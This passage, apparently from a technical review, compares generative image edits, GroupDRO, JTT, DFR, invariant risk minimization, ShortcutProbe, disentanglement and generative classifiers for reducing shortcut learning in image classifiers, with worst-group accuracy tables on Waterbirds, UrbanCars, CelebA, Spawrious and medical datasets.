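Alavi also tested the method on Spawrious, a dataset of dog photographs. According to *Spawrious* (2023), a text-to-image model generated the photographs and a captioning model helped filter out unsuitable ones. The task is to classify each dog as a bulldog, dachshund, labrador or corgi. The dogs appear in desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain settings.

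In training, the one-to-one version associates each breed with one setting, while the many-to-many version associates groups of breeds with groups of settings. Both change these associations in the test images and come in easy, medium and hard forms. On the hardest of these, none of the group-robustness methods in the original paper exceeded 70% accuracy with a pretrained ResNet-50.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Alavi ran the whole pipeline three times per dataset and used the hard form of both Spawrious versions.

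| Dataset | ERM | Generated edits | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 79.4–80.7 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 64.8–76.8 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 42.8 | 35.0–48.3 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | 73.2 | 70.0–78.2 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | 46.5 | 45.1–48.8 |

The gains on four of the five datasets are much larger than the variation between runs, but not all of them show that the method found the right shortcut. In one many-to-many Spawrious run, the four confirmed hypotheses included "lush, tropical background" and "scattered background", but also whether the dog was running or standing. That run still reached 48.8%. Part of the gain may come from more varied backgrounds in general.

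On CelebA, two of the three runs kept no edits and returned the ERM classifier. The third kept two hypotheses, a beard and a sports stadium. To save time, Alavi retrained only the last layer, on 20,000 images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same training without edits. The method had correctly proposed gender as the shortcut, but gender is harder to edit than a background because it isn't confined to a separate part of the image. When gender was edited directly, the checks flagged 11 of 33 edits for changing the hair colour or the person.

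### Most edits did not change the background

With exact edits, the same method reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, so its main limitation was the generated edits. Detectors trained on images with known backgrounds showed that only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, depending on the dataset and the direction of the edit. These figures are lower bounds on the editor's success, because some edits had other aims, such as adding a sailboat. But on the bird photographs with two shortcuts, edits meant to add a feature changed the background type in 13.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for control edits meant to preserve it.

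A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the edits switch it in a quarter of them, chosen at random. It then still matches in

$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 72.5\%$$

of the images, so the classifier can keep using it.

Some shortcuts were even harder to edit. In a preliminary test with hand-written instructions, the best of three editing methods changed the background as intended in about half of attempts on Waterbirds. None of the three added or removed a watermark in more than 9% of attempts. On UrbanCars, repainting the background often also replaced the companion object. This helped because the companion object was another shortcut, but such an imprecise edit could also remove a useful feature.

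The editing was also slow, taking 2 to 14 hours of GPU time per dataset, whereas retraining took at most about 20 minutes.

### Generated backgrounds with contrastive training

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used a newer image generator and changed how the classifier learns from the edits. They assumed that the background was the shortcut. One model located the object, a second traced its outline, and FLUX.1-Fill painted a new background around it from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They generated four new backgrounds for each training image.

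The researchers first trained the network with contrastive learning, the kind of self-supervised learning that von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed, on pairs of images showing the same object against different backgrounds. They then trained a classifier with GroupDRO, which uses group labels.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. MetaShift and NICO++ contain objects photographed in different contexts.

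| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| MetaShift | 61.3 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| NICO++ | 74.9 | 76.1 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds, most of the improvement over ERM could come from GroupDRO. GroupDRO reached 91.6% without the generated images and 89.6% when trained on them without the contrastive stage. The generated images therefore helped on Waterbirds only in combination with contrastive training, if at all. The gains over GroupDRO are much larger on the other two datasets, but Yadav and colleagues report results without the contrastive stage only for Waterbirds.

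### Hiding the evidence that a classifier uses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search for the parts of an image on which the classifier's decision depends and partly hide them, without generating new content. For a photograph of a goose, the program picks a similar class, such as coot. It then removes regions one at a time, choosing whichever best moves the decision from goose towards coot. It fills the selected regions with a mixture of a blurred version, a low-frequency version and the average colour, and trains on the result with the label "goose".

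The table compares accuracy in per cent before and after adding this method to ordinary ImageNet training. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, only the last layer trained | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
| Vision transformer | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
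| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

Most of the large gain with CLIP on ImageNet-R came from how the program filled the regions. Choosing the regions by this search raised accuracy from 31.6% to 34.8%, and the mixed filling raised it to 49.7%. The other two networks gained much less, so the CLIP result may not be typical.

These tests measure accuracy on new styles, not reliance on a known shortcut. The method doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features, since it hides a goose's head as readily as the water around it. This could teach the classifier to use more of the available evidence, but that evidence would still include the shortcut.

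Its filter may also miss the strongest shortcuts. The program keeps an altered image only if the classifier's score falls but its answer is still correct. If the classifier depends so heavily on water that hiding the water changes its answer, the program discards the image. ALIA's confidence filter has a similar weakness.

### Can the editor introduce new errors?

The main objection to generative editing is that the editor may change the object or add new correlations. Image generators learn which things usually appear together, so one asked to put a songbird on a lake might turn the bird into a duck. Training on that image with the old label would teach the classifier to ignore the bird's shape. Even a small share of such mislabeled images can do serious harm when the edits don't address every shortcut.

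In Alavi's preliminary test, InstructPix2Pix, which edits a whole image according to a written instruction, altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits. The vision-language model used to check the edits missed many of these errors, and the object had changed in 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted.

Protecting the object's pixels solved most of this problem. When the editor repainted only the area outside the object, or the program pasted the original object back afterwards, the detectors found no altered objects among the accepted edits. Finding the object's outline is becoming easier. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that a current segmentation model missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of Spawrious images. This protection works for backgrounds but not for shortcuts that overlap the object, such as a watermark across a bird or gender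 in a face.

Traces of the editing can also become a shortcut if they appear in only one class. Goel and colleagues edited only the benign skin lesions, so any flaw that CycleGAN left in the images would have predicted "benign". A second part of their penalty addresses this by requiring similar predictions for each original image and its converted versions. Editing every class in the same way is a simpler precaution.

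Automatic checks become less reliable when the program searches for edits that pass them. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network to invent edits that changed a classifier's predictions, with CLIP as the checker. In the cat and dog images, the network covered most of the image with a pattern that hid the animal. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal in those images, and 92% of the edits that altered the bird in the bird photographs. Replacing CLIP with a perfect checker didn't solve the problem, because the network then found almost no useful edits.

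A person can instead inspect a random sample of the accepted edits. If all 50 edits in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, because $(1 - 0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05$. This exceeds the limit of about 3% that Alavi calculated for the bird photographs when the edits covered only the background. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take about 100 edits without an error.

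None of these checks can distinguish shortcuts from useful features in the context. Alavi's filter separates the object from its surroundings, so it would treat an animal's habitat as something to edit. A person would still need to decide which backgrounds are plausible for each species, as Gao and colleagues did for camera traps.

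## How does augmentation compare with training methods that target shortcuts?

Many methods for removing shortcuts change how the network learns without editing the images. They are an obvious alternative when no reliable edit exists, as with gender in CelebA, but most need other information, such as a group label for every image.

### Giving more weight to small groups

GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the average loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over all images:

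$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\right].$$

The training program keeps a weight for each group. After every batch, it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. On Waterbirds, groups such as the 56 waterbirds on land gain weight. The method needs a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that it also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few images in a small group.

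Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to find the neglected images without group labels for the training set:

1. Train an ordinary network for a short time.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong. If it relies on backgrounds, many of these will be birds on the unusual background.
3. Train a second network in which these images count more, for example 50 times as much.

JTT normally still uses group labels on the validation images to decide how long to train the first network and how much weight to add to the images it gets wrong. Those images can include blurred or mislabelled ones, which then also count 50 times.

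### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a network trained with ERM and replaces only its last layer. It fits the new layer to the network's features for held-out images with group labels, using equal numbers of images from each group. Because the last layer is a linear classifier, fitting it takes little time, and the held-out set can be much smaller than the training set.

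### Looking for features that work in every domain

Invariant risk minimization needs to know which domain each training image came from, but not what the shortcut is. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss $R_e$ of each domain $e$:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2.$$

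Here $\Phi$ is the network's output and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any domain.

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. The best output for a network that uses only colour is therefore $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the first domain and $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the second. No single output is best in both, so the penalty is above zero. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, so the best output is 1.10 in each, and the penalty can be zero. If colour had been equally predictive in both domains, the penalty could not have distinguished colour from shape.

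Domain-adversarial training tries to remove information about the domain from the features. An encoder turns the image into features, one classifier predicts the label from them, and a second classifier predicts the domain. The second classifier tries to lower its own loss $L_{\text{domain}}$, while the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{label}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}.$$

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier trains the two against each other in a single run. It passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so each update that improves the domain classifier also changes the encoder to make the domain harder to predict.

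Domain-adversarial training teaches an encoder to predict the label while hiding the domain, and these goals conflict when the domain is correlated with the label. If most tumour slides come from one hospital, features that identify tumours also help to identify the hospital, so the training penalizes the encoder for representing the disease well. It would also penalize habitat features, because habitat differs between cameras. In DomainBed, neither domain-adversarial training nor invariant risk minimization clearly beat ERM.

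### Searching a trained network for shortcuts

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, use a network's mistakes to find shortcuts in its features. Suppose the network correctly labels one image a waterbird but gives the same label to an image of a landbird. The features it finds in both images may have caused the mistake.

The method needs held-out images with ordinary class labels, but no group labels. It keeps the feature extractor fixed and works in two stages. In the first, it learns a small number of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each image's features $v$ onto them:

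$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v.$$

It chooses the directions so that the last layer still predicts "waterbird" from $s$ alone, both for the real waterbirds and for the landbirds that the network mistook for them. A second term keeps $s$ close to $v$. In the next stage, the program retrains the last layer to minimise

$$\frac{\lambda L_{\text{images}}}{L_{\text{shortcuts}}},$$

where the numerator is the loss on the full features and the denominator is the loss on the projected ones. The new last layer should classify the images correctly but do badly when it has only the suspected shortcut.

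However, the shared feature need not be a shortcut. A landbird may look like a waterbird because it has a long neck, and the method could then teach the classifier to ignore neck length.

### How the methods compare with exact edits

Alavi compared these methods with exact edits on the standard shortcut datasets, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The edits pasted the object onto a random background and, on UrbanCars, also randomised the companion object. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns cover the hard versions of Spawrious.

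| Method | Extra information | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | group labels, training and validation | 77.1 | 66.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
| JTT | group labels, validation | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | held-out class labels | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
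| GroupDRO | group labels, training and validation | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | group labels, validation | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| Exact edits | an editing program | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |

Exact edits did best on both datasets where they were possible. On Waterbirds, they beat DFR by only 1.8 points, but the network trained with them was much less sensitive to the background. Swapping the background changed 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 8.4% for DFR and 13.1% for ERM. DFR also lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 93.8%, while exact edits lowered it only to 97.9%.

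The comparison favours the edits in some ways. Waterbirds and UrbanCars consist of objects pasted onto backgrounds, so the editing program could create new training images the same way the test images were made. Alavi also didn't tune any of the competing methods. JTT, for example, ran on a shorter schedule than its inventors used, and JTT's 80.6% on Waterbirds is well below the published 86.7%.

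ShortcutProbe did surprisingly well on the first three datasets, given how little information it needs. It didn't help on Spawrious, probably because the held-out images had the same shortcuts as the training images and the ERM network made almost no mistakes on them, at most nine per class. That left the method very little to learn from.

### Group labels or a valid edit?

Choosing between training methods that target shortcuts and augmentation mostly means deciding whether to label the shortcut in many images or build an edit that changes it without changing the object. Both require knowing what the shortcut is.

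An annotator can label gender in CelebA at a glance. DFR reached 89.9% on that dataset, while Alavi's generated edits didn't improve on ERM. On Spawrious, GroupDRO beat the generated edits in the one-to-one version (80.1% to 73.2%), but the edits did slightly better than DFR in the many-to-many version (46.5% to 44.1%).

Edits have the advantage when there are several shortcuts, because the number of groups doubles with each one. In Alavi's photographs of cats and dogs, two classes and four shortcuts make 32 groups. Each shortcut misleads in 5% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the others, so the expected number of images in which all four mislead is

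$$8000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05.$$

GroupDRO can't give more weight to a group that has no images, and its worst-group accuracy was 34.4%, while JTT's was 0.2%. An editing program can create as many images of the missing combinations as necessary, and training on exact edits gave 71.3%. JTT also showed a Whac-A-Mole effect on UrbanCars, where it reduced the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the drop caused by a misleading companion object from 10.1 to 16.4 points.

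The edits have to target the shortcuts, though. On the bird photographs with background and watermark shortcuts, Alavi also applied one edit to each image, chosen at random from a list that included flips, crops and colour jitter as well as the two useful edits. Worst-group accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 89.6% for DFR and 98.2% when every edit randomised both shortcuts.

Reweighting also can't show the network a stain colour that none of the training hospitals used, as stain jitter can, because it only changes how often the network sees each training image. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GroupDRO did much worse than the other methods on the camera-trap images.

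### When is it enough to retrain the last layer?

The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network extracts. In the simplest case, there is one core feature and one shortcut, and the output is

$$w_{\text{core}} h_{\text{core}}(x) + w_{\text{shortcut}} h_{\text{shortcut}}(x).$$

Reweighting the features solves the problem when ERM has learned both and gives the shortcut too much weight, but it can't help if ERM never learned $h_{\text{core}}$.

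Alavi's experiments include both cases. To separate the effect of the last layer from that of the other layers, Alavi retrained either the last layer or the whole network with the same exact edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Starting point | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | pretrained | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| Waterbirds | pretrained | 87.7 | 94.0 |
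| UrbanCars | pretrained | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | from scratch | 19.0 | 71.3 |

The pretrained networks had learned a lot about birds and cars from ImageNet, and ordinary training did not erase it. The cat and dog network learned only from its 8,000 training images, in which the shortcuts were easier to use than the animals. When Alavi swapped cats and dogs in the images but left the shortcuts in place, the ERM network's answer never changed to match the new animal. DFR also failed, with a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though Alavi gave it held-out images in which all four shortcuts were random.

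Augmentation can help because it acts while the network is still learning its features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, learning slows once the shortcut has made the loss small. If augmentation randomizes the shortcuts in every image from the start, the network can lower the loss only by learning about the animals.

More pretraining reduced the problem in these experiments but didn't eliminate it. On the birds with watermarks, worst-group accuracy with ERM rose from 54.7% for a small ResNet-18 to 85.4% for a large CLIP model. Exact edits raised these figures to 97.1% and 99.3%.

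### Tests on medical images

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested whether separating the shortcut from the core feature inside the network helps. The three tasks were handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and deposits under the retina in eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images and contradicted it in 95% of images in the hardest test.

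Several of the methods divide the features into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The first predicts the disease and the second predicts the shortcut, and the loss includes a penalty $D$ for any statistical dependence between them:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2).$$

One version of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another estimates their mutual information with an additional network. Müller and Berens also tried adversarial training against the shortcut, and rebalancing, which repeats images from the rarer combinations of label and shortcut. The table gives AUC in per cent on the hardest test, where random guessing scores 50.

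| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

Distance correlation combined with rebalancing was the most consistent method, but rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all of its gain on the digits and X-rays. The combination had a larger benefit only on the eye scans, where the results for rebalancing varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

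Distance correlation may need rebalancing for the same reason that adversarial training struggles with correlated domains. If sex matches the disease label in 95% of images, a part that predicts sex well and a part that predicts disease well can't be independent. Rebalancing removes the correlation, so the two parts can be independent and still predict well. This doesn't explain why mutual information worked well without rebalancing. That method was also slow, taking 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

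The rebalanced network's features still contained the shortcut. On the X-rays, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the network's disease features 67% of the time, compared with 85% after ERM and 54% after distance correlation with rebalancing. A network can therefore do well on reversed data even when its features contain the shortcut.

The study didn't test augmentation. An edit that randomised the shortcut would break the same correlation that rebalancing does, and it would avoid repeating the same few images. But nobody has an exact edit for a patient's sex in an X-ray.

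### Tests with few images and no group labels

Many published comparisons choose settings on validation sets with plenty of images from the small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) removed this advantage in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small datasets with very strong shortcuts that were present in both the training and validation images. They compared GroupDRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions.

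The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This method is a form of augmentation that makes small changes to images to reverse the network's decision, then adds the changed images to the training data. If changing only the background switches the network's prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird", the new image should keep its original label. As with any generated edit, the method still needs a way to check whether the bird has changed too.

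The result is encouraging for augmentation but not fully independent, since Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation. Delzer and Bender may also have put GroupDRO at a disadvantage by applying it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start as its inventors did.

Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed group labels. Obtaining these labels automatically, by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision, worked poorly when the features were complex or the smaller groups had very few images. Choosing settings also became unreliable because the validation set had so few images from those groups. This would affect the choice of an augmentation's strength too.

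### Why ordinary regularisation is too blunt

Penalties on large weights require neither edited training data nor shortcut labels. But *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) proves that, in a linear model, common penalties can suppress core features along with shortcuts, or even strengthen the shortcuts.

A small example shows why penalizing large weights may not remove a shortcut. Suppose a core feature $u$ and a shortcut $s$ are always equal in the training data, and the label is $y = u$. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when both weights are 0.5. Making it stronger shrinks the core feature's weight as much as the shortcut's. An L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values, is the same for any two non-negative weights that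 add up to 1, so the model may put all the weight on the shortcut. If the shortcut's values are twice as large, so that $s = 2u$, the L1 penalty is smallest when only the shortcut has a nonzero weight.

To avoid this, some methods apply a larger penalty to features that seem to have little causal effect on the label. Hong and colleagues point out that these methods depend on accurate estimates of those effects, which are hard to get when the shortcut and the core feature occur together.

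Like L1 and L2 penalties, targeted augmentation penalizes weights in a linear model, but only the weight of the feature it changes. Someone who knows which feature is the shortcut can therefore choose an edit that changes it, whereas L1 and L2 penalties offer no way to use that knowledge.

### Classifying with a generative model

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, propose a method that needs neither augmentation nor group labels. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and then picks the class with the highest value of

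$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The image classifier uses a diffusion model that takes the class as an input. To classify a photograph, it adds random noise to the photograph and has the model predict that noise once for each class. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the class with the lowest average prediction error.

The argument is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts most of the labels, whereas a generative model has to model the whole image. It must learn what a waterbird looks like even if the water is enough to predict the class.

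The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA, for a new hospital in Camelyon17, and for the worst region in the FMoW satellite images. The researchers trained every network from scratch and used no group labels, even to choose settings. Without group labels, DFR can only balance the classes.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | DFR, classes balanced | Generative classifier |
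|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 42.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 35.8 |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large, but part of it comes from a better classifier overall, since in-distribution accuracy also rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as ordinary networks. Their out-of-distribution accuracy was higher than that relation predicts on CelebA, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. But balancing the classes did almost as well on CelebA.

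The generative classifier's 79.4% on Waterbirds is also well below the 94.0% that Alavi reached with exact edits, but only Alavi's network was pretrained. The methods are somewhat easier to compare on Camelyon17, because Gao and colleagues also trained from scratch there. Their stain jitter reached 90.5%, about the same as the generative classifier, although the networks and the ERM baselines differed.

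A generative classifier has no rule for distinguishing shortcuts from core features. It weighs each feature by how well it predicts the class, so a background that matched the label more reliably than the bird's visible shape would still get more weight. It is also slow because it needs several predictions for every possible class, which is manageable for two kinds of bird but takes a lot of computation for the 182 labels in iWildCam.
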